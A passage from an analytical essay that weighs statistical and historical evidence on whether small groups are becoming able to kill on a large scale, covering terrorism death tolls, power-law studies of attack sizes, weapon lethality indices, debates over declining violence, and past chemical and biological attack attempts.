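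American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19. The CIA came to favour a laboratory origin in January 2025, with low confidence, according to Klepper (2025), *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*. The FBI and the Department of Energy also favoured a laboratory origin, while four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council still favoured a natural one, according to a memo from that month that the campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained and described in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. In June 2026 Gabbard released more records and alleged that they showed a laboratory origin. Çebi Demir (2026), in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress*, wrote that nobody had independently verified them and that the agencies had still reached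 no definitive conclusion.

Even proof of a leak would be weak evidence that fewer and fewer people can kill millions on purpose. It would show that one accident can kill on that scale and that laboratories with trained staff and government money were handling viruses capable of it, but not that a lone "weirdo" could do the same. That fear was behind the "bioterror" half of Rees's wager, the half that matters most for minimum group size. Because the wager also covered "bioerror", he could have won it without learning much about either.

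### Forecasters who also ask for prevention

Both forecasts were conditional, because Allison's was for "the current path" and the commission's began with "unless". Allison and the commission wanted governments to prevent what they forecast, so a defender can credit their warnings for the years without an attack. Pinker's favourite example of a false alarm, the Y2K bug, has the same weakness. People feared that computers would fail when the year 2000 arrived, but companies and governments spent heavily on repairing their software first. A better argument for his side is that some countries that did much less also had few problems.

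Both terrorism forecasts were conditional, so we can ask whether their conditions were met. After 2004 governments removed weapons-usable uranium from a number of countries and guarded much of the rest better, so the world arguably left Allison's "current path". The commission's condition is easier to check, because the commission graded the government's progress itself. In January 2010 it gave the United States an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. By the commission's own account, decisive action had not been taken on the danger it thought most likely, yet the attack did not happen. Four years remained before the deadline, and policing may have improved in ways that a report card on preparedness would not measure. But the small groups known to have tried biological weapons mostly ran into technical problems of their own, which are hard to credit to any warning.

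Both forecasts would have been easier to judge if they had also given the chance of an attack if governments followed the recommendations. If Allison had written "50 per cent on the current path and 10 per cent if we secure the material", a decade without an attack would have counted against him only to the extent that the material stayed unsecured. Because he gave one number and a condition, an attack could have supported his forecast, but it would have been hard to show he was wrong if none occurred.

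Allison could be right that uranium should be locked up even if he is wrong about the odds of an attack. If a nuclear explosion in a city would kill 100,000 people, a 50 per cent chance of one amounts to 50,000 expected deaths and a 2 per cent chance to 2,000, and locking up the material is probably worth the money in both cases. The difference matters far more for the sweeping measures that Bostrom discusses, such as much more intrusive policing of everyone. Those have large and certain downsides, and a government that would accept them if the chance were 50 per cent might reasonably refuse if it were 2 per cent.

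## How many people did the deadliest attacks take?

Allison, Garwin and the commission forecast attacks that never happened. For actual attacks, we can calculate the number of deaths per attacker. This number should have risen if small groups had been gaining power to kill and using it.

### The attacks

The table lists some of the deadliest attacks by one person or a small group since the 1920s, with a few recent ones for comparison. The death counts exclude the attackers.

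| Date | Attack | Kind | Attackers | Deaths | Deaths per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | School in Bath, Michigan | Bombing | 1 | 44 | 44 |
| 1961 | Circus in Niterói, Brazil | Fire | 3 (disputed) | 503 | 168 |
| 1978 | Cinema Rex, Abadan, Iran | Fire | 4 (disputed) | 377–470 | 94–118 |
| 1990 | Happy Land nightclub, New York | Fire | 1 | 87 | 87 |
| 1995 | Oklahoma City | Bombing | 2 | 168 | 84 |
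| March 2001 | Shijiazhuang, China | Bombing | 1 | 108 | 108 |
| 11 September 2001 | New York, Washington, Pennsylvania | Aircraft | 19 | 2,977 | 157 |
| 2002 | China Northern Flight 6136 | Fire | 1 | 111 | 111 |
| 2003 | Daegu subway, South Korea | Fire | 1 | 192 | 192 |
| 2011 | Oslo and Utøya, Norway | Bombing, shooting | 1 | 77 | 77 |
| 2015 | Germanwings Flight 9525 | Aircraft | 1 | 149 | 149 |
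| 2016 | Orlando nightclub | Shooting | 1 | 49 | 49 |
| 2016 | Nice, France | Vehicle | 1 | 86 | 86 |
| 2017 | Las Vegas | Shooting | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2019 | Christchurch, New Zealand | Shooting | 1 | 51 | 51 |
| 2024 | Concert hall near Moscow | Shooting, fire | 4 | at least 145 | 36 |
| 2025 | Bondi Beach, Sydney | Shooting | 2 | 15 | 7.5 |

Several of these figures can be disputed. A Brazilian court convicted three men over the Niterói fire, but others have suspected an electrical fault. In Iran, the monarchy and its opponents blamed each other for the Cinema Rex fire. Oklahoma City had 84 deaths per attacker counting both men convicted of the conspiracy, or 168 counting only the man who was there on the day. The 2001 figure includes only the hijackers as attackers. If fifty other people knowingly helped them, deaths per attacker fall from 157 to 43.

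For some very deadly attacks, the number of people involved is not publicly known. The bombing of Air India Flight 182 in 1985 killed 329 people, and Canadian courts convicted one man and acquitted two others. An insurgent organization with thousands of members was behind a 2017 truck bombing in Mogadishu that killed almost 600 people, but outsiders do not know how many of those members were involved.

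In eight of the seventeen attacks, the attackers killed with fire, an aircraft or a vehicle. These eight include the five with the most deaths per attacker. In the other nine, the attackers used guns or bombs, along with fire in the attack near Moscow. No attack in the table used a new kind of weapon. Fire is as old as any weapon, and other people had built the aircraft and the vehicle for ordinary purposes. The few chemical or biological attacks by small groups killed too few people to appear in the table.

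The same kind of weapon can kill more people when the target is bigger. In 1955 a bomb on an American airliner killed all 44 people aboard. The Air India bomb killed more than seven times as many, largely because airliners had grown. The toll also depends on people other than the attacker. After the Daegu fire, South Korean courts convicted subway staff of negligence as well as the man who started it. The Germanwings co-pilot controlled an airliner only because a company had trained and employed him, so his case is poor evidence of what a member of the public could do.

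### Has the record risen?

The highest confirmed toll for a single attacker in the table rose from 44 in 1927 to 87 in 1990, and then to 108, 111 and 192 between 2001 and 2003. It has not risen in the twenty-three years since. Disputed cases could change this sequence a good deal. A man confessed to starting the 1944 circus fire in Hartford, Connecticut, which killed about 167 people, but later took his confession back. If his confession was true, most of the rise had already happened by 1944. American investigators attributed the 1999 crash of EgyptAir Flight 990, which killed 217 people, to a relief pilot's actions, while Egypt blamed a mechanical fault. Malaysian investigators could not establish why Flight 370 disappeared in 2014 with 239 people aboard.

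A record is a bad measure of a trend because it can rise but never fall. If twelve attacks all came from the same unchanging pattern, the first would set a record automatically, the second would have a one-in-two chance of beating it, the third would have a one-in-three chance of beating both, and so on. That adds up to about three records on average, with no trend. The table's eleven lone attackers and the Hartford fire make twelve, and they set three records, at Bath, Hartford and Daegu. The twelve are not a random sample, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a rising record is weak evidence of a trend.

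Even the apparent rise is weak if small groups are included. If the court was right, slightly more people died per attacker at Niterói in 1961 than in September 2001.

The table also gives upper limits on the smallest group able to kill a given number of people. By 2003 at the latest, one person could kill nearly 200 people. By 2001 at the latest, nineteen could kill nearly 3,000, though they had an organization behind them. No smaller group has killed as many since. The deadliest attack of recent years, by Hamas on Israel in October 2023, killed 1,150 people according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by an Australian think tank. Several thousand people took part, so they killed fewer than one person each. The deadliest attacks of 2024 and 2025 in the same survey killed 237 and 120 people respectively.

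### The size of attacks since 1968

A table of the deadliest attacks leaves out nearly all the evidence, since most attacks kill at most two people. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) used a database of more than 28,000 attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2006, of which 9,101 killed somebody. Those deadly attacks killed 4.35 people on average, but the standard deviation was over seven times as large, a spread typical of a heavy-tailed distribution.

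Above about a dozen deaths, the data closely fitted a *power law*, in which multiplying the toll by a fixed factor always divides the frequency by a fixed factor. Attacks that killed at least twice as many people were about 2.6 times rarer, and attacks that killed at least ten times as many were about 24 times rarer. The three researchers illustrate how slow this decline is by imagining that the heights of Americans followed a power law with roughly the same average as now. About 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

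The size of attacks showed no lasting trend. The typical toll fluctuated around the same level for nearly four decades. Attacks large enough for the power law to apply came every 6.9 days on average between 1977 and 1997 and every 5.3 days between 1998 and 2006, a difference smaller than the ordinary variation within either period. Attacks became more common over the years, but the increase was mainly in small ones.

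In 1998 the database changed hands and began to include many more domestic attacks. The fitted curve shifted at the same time, towards relatively fewer very large attacks. Clauset and colleagues think the change in coverage probably explains the shift, but its effect would be hard to separate from that of a real change in terrorism around 1998.

A larger problem for studying small groups is that the figures measure deaths per attack, not per attacker. If the usual team had shrunk from six people to three while attacks killed as many people as before, deaths per attacker would have doubled, but these figures would not have changed.

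### Was September 2001 a freak?

The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest attack in the data, the 2007 truck bombings at Sinjar in Iraq, which killed about 500. This gap could mean that terrorists had acquired a new kind of power. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) tested whether an attack that large was surprising given all the other attacks.

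They removed the New York attack from the data, then asked how often the remaining pattern would produce an attack that killed at least 2,749 people, the toll they used for New York alone. The simplest version of the calculation starts with the 994 attacks that killed ten people or more between 1968 and 2007. Under the fitted power law, the chance that any one of these kills at least 2,749 is (2,749/10)^−1.4, or about 1 in 2,600. The expected number of attacks that large is therefore 994/2,600, or about 0.38, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^−0.38, or 32 per cent.

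The curve is uncertain because a few large attacks largely determine its upper end. Clauset and Woodard therefore drew 10,000 random samples from the data, refitted the curve to each and averaged the results. This gave 30 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 20 to 40. When they also re-estimated where the power law began for each sample, they got 35 per cent, with an interval from 18 to 67. Two other heavy-tailed curves that fitted about as well gave 19 and 11 per cent. Clauset and Woodard's overall estimate is 11 to 35 per cent. Data from another source, the Global Terrorism Database, gave 53 per cent, but with an interval from 12 to 85.

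None of these figures makes the New York attack extremely unlikely. An event with a one-in-five chance of happening in forty years needs no special explanation, so the attack's size alone is weak evidence that small groups had become more capable. It also doesn't show that they hadn't, because the method ignores who carried out each attack and how many people took part.

The method also assumes that the process behind the attacks stays the same over time. Clauset and Woodard say it would be foolish to believe this in a strong sense, but they got a similar result from the data before 1998, which suggests that the risk had not changed dramatically. A published reply, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), questions whether history alone can predict rare human acts. A forecaster using past cases in 1864 would have expected no American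 president to be assassinated in the next forty years, but three were. The reply also cites research showing that terrorist attacks come in clusters, whereas the calculation treats each as independent.

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack on the scale of New York between 2012 and 2021, which depended heavily on the number of deadly attacks. They put it at 19 to 46 per cent with about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, as in 2007, 4 to 12 per cent with 400 a year, and 64 to 94 per cent with 10,000. No such attack occurred, which is unsurprising at the two lower rates. Under their power law, doubling the number of attacks typically makes the largest one about 1.6 times as deadly, even if no attacker becomes more capable. Some of the apparent rise in the worst attacks in the table may therefore only mean that there were more attacks, or that more of them were recorded.

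### One person or a group?

If technology were reducing the need for accomplices, the number of people killed by lone attackers should be getting closer to the number killed by groups. *Deadlier in the U.S.?* (2015), by the political scientist Brian Phillips, compared the two in fifteen developed countries between 1970 and 2010, using the Global Terrorism Database and the sociologist Ramón Spaaij's data on lone attacks. It found that attacks by organizations were generally far deadlier, but that in the United States lone attackers were usually deadlier than groups. Phillips's summary for Good Authority after the Orlando shooting, *Are lone wolves or terrorist groups more deadly?* (2016), gives an average of almost one death per group attack and about half that for the typical lone attack.

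Phillips attributes the American exception to strong counterterrorism. Agencies that monitor calls and internet traffic have more chances to catch people who talk to each other, so organized plots fail more often and individuals carry out more of the attacks that succeed. This explanation doesn't require lone attackers in America to have become more capable. He suggests that easier access to high-capacity guns may be one reason lone attackers there also kill more people than those elsewhere.

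Spaaij's data are more relevant to the trend. According to War on the Rocks, an American website on defence, lone attacks killed an average of 0.62 people, compared with 1.6 for all terrorist attacks in the same countries. Terrorism as a whole became deadlier over the period, but lone attacks did not. The data do not include the 2011 attack in Norway, which would have raised the average for lone attacks, but not to the average for all attacks.

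Many attackers do not intend to kill anyone, which makes such averages hard to interpret. Turner, Chermak and Freilich (2021), in *Attacks from lone terrorists in the US are more severe*, therefore studied only fatal attacks, 230 of them, all in the United States. An attack by an informal or formal group killed about 0.6 people for every one killed in a lone attack, and an attack by people acting together without a clear group killed about 0.4. Most of these differences were marginal. They were larger when the researchers also counted the injured, with the ratios falling to about 0.3 and 0.2. Lone attackers remained deadlier when the researchers excluded the September 2001 attacks, the Oklahoma City bombing or both.

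The sample leaves out every attack that killed nobody, so it cannot show who is more likely to succeed. The analysis also adjusts for the number of perpetrators, which is awkward when one of the groups being compared acts alone by definition. Still, the result agrees with Phillips's finding for the United States.

All these comparisons count deaths per attack. Dividing by the number of attackers makes lone attackers look deadlier relative to groups. If an average of three people took part in the attacks behind Spaaij's figure of 1.6, they killed 0.53 people each, slightly fewer than the lone attackers did. Whether lone attackers are deadlier than groups can therefore depend on whether deaths are counted per attack or per attacker.

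The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that lone attackers carried out 93 per cent of fatal terrorist attacks in the West over the past five years, and that their plots were three times as likely to succeed as plots by two or more people. Most of those attacks killed very few people. Two attackers, a father and son, carried out the Bondi Beach attack, the deadliest terrorist attack in Australia's history.

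### Why a trend is hard to prove or exclude

Different collections of attacks show different trends. *Physical Attacks on the Railway System* (Iffländer, Buder and colleagues, 2023), a study of threats to German railways, covers 127 attacks on railways around the world since the nineteenth century. It reports that both the number of attacks and the average number of people hurt have increased since the last decades of the twentieth century. Methods also became more varied. Bombs had dominated since the Second World War, but knives, obstacles and fire made up a large share in the 2010s. In most decades, groups carried out most of the attacks.

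The rise in the number of attacks may come partly from the search, which covered only English and German sources, mostly online, and so probably missed many older attacks. Another database that Iffländer and colleagues mention has about 540 attacks and security incidents on railways between the early 1970s and 2011, more than four times as many in a much shorter period. Missing attacks are less likely to explain the rise in average harm, because searches tend to miss small attacks, and adding those to the early decades would lower the averages for those decades. But that rise comes from a few events, mainly the train bombings in Madrid in 2004, which killed about 190 people, and in Mumbai in 2006, which killed 207. It is now unclear how many people carried out the Mumbai bombings, because in 2025 an Indian court acquitted all twelve men convicted of them.

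The Institute for Economics & Peace finds that terrorism in general, by contrast, has become less deadly over the past decade, with deaths worldwide falling from 10,882 in 2015 to 5,582 in 2025. The average attack killed 1.8 people in 2025, down from 2.1 a year earlier. Almost all the deaths were in countries at war, so these totals depend mostly on wars in places such as Iraq, Syria and the Sahel, the belt of Africa south of the Sahara.

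Terrorists kill few enough people in the West that one attack can account for a large share of a year's deaths. The Nice attack killed 86 of the 194 people who died in Western terrorist attacks in 2016. Western deaths rose by 280 per cent in 2025, to 57, and the two men at Bondi Beach killed as many people as all terrorists in the West had killed in 2024. The institute also says that the average Western attack killed about 3.5 people in 2017 and just over one in 2025. But its own totals give an average of 0.8 for 2017 (146 deaths in 176 attacks) and 1.1 for 2025 (57 deaths in 53 attacks), which is a rise.

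Longer records would help less than one might hope. Suppose the chance of an attack as deadly as New York's was 1 per cent a year before 2001, near the top of Clauset and Woodard's range, and then doubled to 2 per cent because small groups had become more capable. The chance of no such attack in the next 25 years would be 78 per cent at the old rate and 60 per cent at the new one. Since none has happened, the evidence slightly favours the old rate. A tenfold increase to 10 per cent would have left only a 7 per cent chance of 25 years without such an attack, so the record is fairly good evidence against a change that large. Researchers would need about 150 years without an attack to reject the doubled rate at the usual 5 per cent level.

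## Weapons grew far deadlier, but did violent death become more common?

The record of terrorist attacks is too short to show a modest change in what small groups can do. War and murder kill far more people, and historians have estimates for both that go back centuries. If deadlier weapons led directly to more killing, those estimates should show a clear increase.

### Dupuy's lethality index

In *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a study by the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization for the US Army, the retired American colonel and military historian Trevor Dupuy tried to measure the deadliness of every important weapon since antiquity. For each weapon he multiplied the number of strikes it could make in an hour, the number of people one strike could hit, the chance that a hit would put someone out of action, and factors for range, accuracy and reliability.

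Dupuy assumed that a skilled man could strike 100 blows an hour with a sword and that one blow in five would disable an opponent, which gives the sword a score of 100 × 0.2, or 20. A machine gun of the First World War could fire 16,000 rounds an hour, allowing for overheating, and scores 16,000 × 0.8 × 1.775 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 12,700. The range factor, 1.775, grows with the square root of distance. For tanks and aircraft, Dupuy added up the scores of the weapons aboard, multiplied by the square root of the speed, and added a bonus for the ability to survive hits.

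| Weapon | Lethality index | Multiple of the sword |
|---|---|---|
| Sword | 20 | 1 |
| Longbow | 34 | 1.7 |
| 17th-century musket | 19 | 1 |
| 18th-century flintlock musket | 47 | 2.4 |
| 18th-century 12-pounder cannon | 3,970 | 200 |
| Magazine rifle, 1903 | 778 | 39 |
| French 75 mm field gun | 340,000 | 17,000 |
| Fighter-bomber, Second World War | 3,037,900 | 152,000 |
| 20-kiloton atomic bomb | 48,550,000 | 2.4 million |
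| One-megaton hydrogen bomb | 661,500,000 | 33 million |

The largest jumps came with explosive shells and nuclear weapons, which hit everyone in an area instead of one person at a time. Dupuy's index makes these jumps look even larger because he assumed that targets stand in a packed mass, with four square feet per person. A 20-kiloton bomb would then hit 48.5 million people. The somewhat smaller Hiroshima bomb killed roughly 140,000, or about one person for every 350 in Dupuy's figure. He intended the numbers only for comparing weapons.

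### Sixty million times in a century

The physicist Guillermo Lemarchand (2010), in *Ciencia para la paz y en beneficio de la humanidad*, charted a very similar index over time. He found that the deadliest available weapon became only five times deadlier between the fifth century BC and the early nineteenth century, then doubled in deadliness during the nineteenth. In the twentieth century it became 60 million times deadlier. That is about 25.8 doublings, or one every 3.9 years, which is growth of about 20 per cent a year.

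The size of the increase depends heavily on which weapons are compared. Lemarchand puts everything before the nineteenth century at 50 or below, although Dupuy gave an eighteenth-century cannon 3,970. On Dupuy's figures, the one-megaton bomb is 850,000 times as lethal as the 1903 rifle but only 2,000 times as lethal as the French field gun, which was already in service in 1900. Spread over a century, those increases give doubling times of about five and nine years.

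The growth was also uneven. The Soviet Union tested the largest bomb ever exploded, at about 50 megatons, in 1961. Governments then mostly built smaller warheads, because accurate missiles made very large ones unnecessary. If the doubling had continued from 1961, the deadliest weapon of 2026 would be more than 100,000 times as powerful as that bomb. Lemarchand's doubling time therefore describes a period of rapid invention that ended decades ago, and it is not a sound basis for forecasts.

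### What the index leaves out

Both indices give a score per weapon, without accounting for its cost or the number of people needed to make and use it. Dupuy's own study allowed 20 men for each Napoleonic cannon, including the gun crew, ammunition carriers and horse handlers. The cannon's score of 3,970 is therefore about 200 per man, four times the flintlock's score instead of 84 times. Wellerstein estimates that 485,000 people had worked on the Manhattan Project, so the atomic bomb's score is about 100 per person, equal to the score of five swords. This understates the bomb's lethality per person, because the same plants could go on to make many more bombs, but it shows that the index is a poor guide to how few people are needed to kill very many.

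Dupuy also deliberately left out the user's skill, because he wanted to measure the weapon alone. A longbow scores nearly twice as much as a seventeenth-century musket on his index, but armies gave up the bow, partly because a recruit could learn to fire a musket in weeks while a good archer needed years of practice. The index therefore records one of the more important changes in who could kill as a decline in lethality.

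The figures also leave out defence, since Dupuy assumed ideal conditions and no countermeasures. Lemarchand excluded chemical and biological weapons because he had no reliable data on them. People who worry about small groups fear those weapons most, so his 60-million-fold rise mainly describes governments with nuclear arsenals.

The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization identified eighteen major advances in lethality between the long Macedonian pike of about 359 BC and the atomic bomb, and found that the later ones came increasingly from teams working on an individual's idea. It thought the atomic bomb was the only invention that had changed the balance of power by itself. With every other weapon, someone first had to work out new tactics and train an army in them.

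### Why battlefield deaths did not keep pace

Soldiers spread out over more ground. For each of four periods, Dupuy estimated the area that a force of 100,000 men occupied and added up the index values of all the weapons it carried.

| War | Area held by 100,000 men (square miles) | Men per square mile | Combined index (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | 8 | 12,400 | 5.5 |
| American Civil War | 10 | 9,700 | 14.3 |
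| First World War | 140 | 700 | 232.8 |
| Second World War | 1,727 | 58 | 1,280.5 |

From the first period to the last, firepower rose about 230-fold and the area about 215-fold. In the two wars between those periods, armies had roughly half as much ground for each unit of firepower, which fits the view that generals were slow to adjust to rifles and machine guns. Dupuy considered the areas accurate only to the nearest order of magnitude. He thought troops spread out for human more than technical reasons. In a 1989 paper quoted in the Dupuy Institute's *Human Factors In Warfare* (2017), he wrote that they disperse to reduce the effects of firepower, and he traced this to fear.

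Overall, battle losses fell as weapons grew deadlier. In the sixteenth century the losing army typically had 40 per cent of its men killed or wounded and the winner 10 per cent, according to figures that Dupuy took from the historian Gaston Bodart. In the Napoleonic Wars the losers lost 20 per cent and the winners 15. The Dupuy Institute's *The Effects Of Dispersion On Combat* (2017) describes daily loss rates as level from the 1600s to the 1800s and then steadily declining through the Arab-Israeli wars. Dupuy himself had dated the start of the decline earlier. According to the Dupuy Institute, loss rates in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war were similar to those in the hard-fought battles of the Second World War, and both were lower than in the First.

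Total deaths can rise even when the daily rate falls. Napoleonic battles usually ended within a day or two, whereas Verdun lasted ten months, and the armies of 1914 were far larger. Some nine million soldiers died in the First World War. Historians also disagree about the longer run. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, February 26, 2021* (2021), a post on a military history blog, argues that gunpowder made battles deadlier, as well as weapons. But it also puts Roman battle deaths between 200 and 168 BC at roughly 8 to 9 per cent of the soldiers engaged. Bodart's Napoleonic figures, with one man killed for every 3.5 wounded, give only 3 to 4 per cent killed, though some of the wounded died later.

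An army can protect itself by spreading out, but the audience at a concert cannot. Dupuy's assumption of one person per four square feet is therefore unrealistic for an army but quite realistic for some of the places that small groups attack, because a standing crowd packs about that tightly.

Medicine also lowered the toll, so counts of the dead understate how much violence there still is. *Understanding Combat Casualty Care Statistics* (Holcomb and colleagues, 2006) calculated that 19 per cent of American battle casualties died in the Second World War, 16 per cent in Vietnam and 9 per cent in the first years of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Tanisha Fazal's *Dead Wrong?* (2014) argues that war appears to have declined partly because a smaller share of wounded soldiers die. For crime, *Murder and Medicine* (Harris and colleagues, 2002) found that the share of serious assaults in the United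 States that ended in death fell by about 70 per cent between 1960 and 1999, and attributed most of this to better emergency care.

Nuclear weapons, the deadliest ever made, have killed nobody in war since 1945. Lemarchand counts 70,586 nuclear warheads in 1986 and about 23,360 in 2009, and estimates that their explosive power fell from the equivalent of about seven tonnes of TNT per living person in the 1960s and 1970s to 1.2 tonnes. The usual explanation for their disuse is deterrence, meaning that a government that fires first expects to lose its own cities. This has been a tense arrangement. By Lemarchand's count, American warning systems gave 1,152 false alarms of nuclear attack between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week.

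Deterrence works on attackers who have something to lose and whom the victim can identify. It would do little to stop an anonymous attacker who expected to die. States have kept nuclear weapons from such people by controlling the bombs and the material needed to make them.

### The case for a long decline

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker made the best-known argument that violence has fallen, comparing deaths with population. War killed an average of 524 people per 100,000 each year in the stateless societies for which he found figures. His figure for the whole world in the twentieth century was about 60, even including genocides and man-made famines. The murder rate in western Europe fell ten- to fiftyfold between the late Middle Ages and the twentieth century. Deaths in war fell from almost 300 per 100,000 people a year during the Second World War to almost 30 during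 the Korean War and less than one in the early 2000s.

Pinker attributes the decline in violence to governments taking over the punishment of crime, along with trade, literacy and a widening concern for strangers. He argues that weapons matter much less than whether people want to use them. Europeans had far better weapons in 1950 than in 1350 and murdered each other far less often.

His critics mostly accept the figures for murder but object to his conclusions about war, where deaths follow a heavy-tailed distribution. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts of the last two thousand years, each with at least 3,000 deaths. They adjusted the tolls for population growth and used methods designed for extreme events, with the number of people alive as an upper limit. They estimated that the true average toll is probably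 at least three times the recorded average, because the record is unlikely to include the worst wars that the same process could produce. Wars that killed more than ten million people came about a century apart on average, with large variation, so several decades without one are ordinary. If such wars started at random once a century on average, the chance of none in the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 would be 44 per cent.

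The argument became personal enough that *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) has a glossary entry headed "Pseudo-empiricism or Pinker Problem". Pinker replied that he had discussed heavy tails in his book and had never claimed a great war was impossible, only that violence had fallen.

In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset looked for trends in the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found that if the rate at which wars begin and the distribution of their sizes had never changed, the chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War would be about 43 per cent. The long peace among great powers since then would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant change.

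Clauset's result doesn't rule out a real decline. There are too few data to tell one from a lucky run, and the two would probably look much the same by now. *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (Cunen, Hjort and Nygård, 2020) modelled the full range of sizes of the same 95 wars, not only the largest, and found signs that wars had become less deadly, most likely from about 1950. Its method uses more of the data, but a fall in the size of typical wars is weaker evidence about the rare enormous ones.

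The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, in *Only the Dead* (2019), separated how often wars start from how deadly they become. Because a world with more countries has more opportunities for war, he measured how often pairs of countries in a position to fight each other did so. This rate rose unevenly until the end of the Cold War, then dropped. But on his evidence, a war that begins small today is about as likely to become enormous as one that began small in 1850, and its participants may now have nuclear weapons.

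Lemarchand (2010), in *Búsqueda de señales de actividad tecnológica en la galaxia*, a paper about the search for extraterrestrial civilizations, combines deaths in wars and terrorist attacks into a single pattern. He extends its heavy tail far beyond any observed war and concludes that an event that kills everyone is possible within the next few centuries. Clauset extrapolated more cautiously and estimated a median wait of about 1,300 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, with a very wide range. Neither calculation can account for weapons that didn't exist when the wars in the data took place.

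### Small societies and large ones

Pinker's comparison of tribes with states has a different weakness, which is that it measures deaths as a share of population. If one man dies in a feud in a village of 100 people, the village has lost 1 per cent. A country of 100 million would have to lose a million people to match that. A village may also send a quarter of its people to fight, which no large country could do.

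Two studies in 2017 tested whether population size alone could explain the difference. Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt, in *Annual War Deaths in Small-Scale versus State Societies Scale with Population Size Rather than Violence*, compared 24 societies without states, 11 chimpanzee communities and the countries that fought in the two world wars. Larger human populations lost more people in war each year, but a smaller share of their members. Rahul Oka and colleagues, in *Population Is the Main Driver of War Group Size and Conflict Casualties*, used data on 295 societies and 430 conflicts, some over four thousand years old. Larger populations had more fighters, but a smaller share of their people fought, and casualties rose with the number of fighters.

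Suppose, for illustration, that war deaths grow as population to the power 0.75. A society 10,000 times larger than another would then lose 1,000 times as many people in war. The share of its people killed would be only a tenth as large, even though they were no more peaceful.

For somebody choosing where to live, the lower share matters most, and Pinker can fairly say that people are less likely to die violently in a large state. The two studies undermine the further claim that people in states have become less inclined to fight. Falk and Hildebolt think that larger populations suffered more war deaths because they invented better weapons and strategies. If so, the growth in absolute tolls came from large organized societies, not from small bands with better tools.

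### War and murder now

Recent figures for war are worse than those Pinker had in 2011. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research centre that counts deaths in conflicts, recorded 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, more than in any other year since 1946. It put all deaths from organized violence that year at nearly 160,000. *Conflict Trends* (2025), by Siri Aas Rustad of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), uses the same data and gives about 129,000 battle deaths for 2024, the fourth-highest annual toll since the Cold War ended. That is about 1.6 per 100,000 people, well above the rate in the early 2000s but far below the rate during the Korean War. The war in Ukraine accounts for more than half of these battle deaths. The counts omit people who die of hunger or disease because of a war, who often outnumber those killed in the violence.

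Murder kills more people than war in most years. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime's *Global Study on Homicide* (2023) estimated 458,000 homicides in 2021. That was 5.8 per 100,000 people, down from nearly 7 in 2000. The 2021 total is roughly 80 times the number of people terrorists killed in 2025. So a worldwide rate of violent death mostly measures ordinary murders, typically with one killer and one victim, plus any wars under way.

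### What an average can hide

The long fall in murder is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which deadlier tools lead almost automatically to more deaths. Millions of people could have bought far better weapons than their ancestors had, but most of them never wanted to kill anyone. The decline may also mean that fewer people are willing to kill at all, which would slightly weaken the third premise of the shared argument, that a small share of people would kill on a very large scale if they could.

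It is hard to say how much weaker, because most murderers are not trying to kill a crowd. The murder rate in the United States in 2017 was little more than half its 1991 level, yet the deadliest shooting by a lone gunman in the country's history took place that year, in Las Vegas.

The average can also fall while the risk of something that has never happened grows. Suppose the world halved its murders, saving 229,000 lives a year, while a new invention created a one in 2,000 chance each year that a single person would kill a billion people. That would be 500,000 expected deaths a year, more than all the murders before the halving. Yet there would be a 97.5 per cent chance of no such attack in the next fifty years, and without one the statistics would show that violent death had become much rarer.

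## Why have small groups killed so few with chemical and biological weapons?

If one person ever killed a billion people, it would probably be with a disease, because a disease can spread without further help from whoever released it. Yet the deadliest known biological attack by an individual or small group killed five people, and the deadliest nerve-agent attack by a private group killed 14. Governments have killed far more people with such weapons. In March 1988, Iraqi aircraft killed several thousand people in one day with chemical weapons in the Kurdish town of Halabja. Such weapons can therefore kill many people, so something else must explain why private groups have killed so few.

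### The main attempts

The table sets the best-documented attempts beside the Soviet biological programme, the largest any state has run.

| Attempt | People | Money | Time | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshee poisonings, Oregon, 1984 | About 12 | Not known | Months | 0 (751 ill) |
| Aum Shinrikyo, biological attacks | About 12, plus helpers who often did not know | Millions of dollars, including the chemical work | 1990 to 1995, with a break | 0 known |
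| Aum Shinrikyo, Tokyo subway, 1995 | 10 on the day | As above | About two years | 13 or 14 |
| Al-Qaeda, biological programme | A handful | $2,000 to $4,000 to start | 1999 to 2001 | 0 |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | 1, according to the FBI | A government laboratory's equipment | Some 20 years of earlier experience | 5 |
| Soviet state programme | At least 65,000 at its height | At least 1.5 billion roubles in 15 years, for its civilian arm | 1920s to 1990s | At least 66, in an accident |

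Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect whose leader decided that it should hasten the end of the world. No other private group has tried as hard to make biological weapons. In *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), US Senate staff reported that the sect had 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide and more than $1 billion in assets. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, later led a team that interviewed and corresponded with the sect's former leaders. The team published what it learned in *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), and Bleek drew broader lessons about terrorism in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

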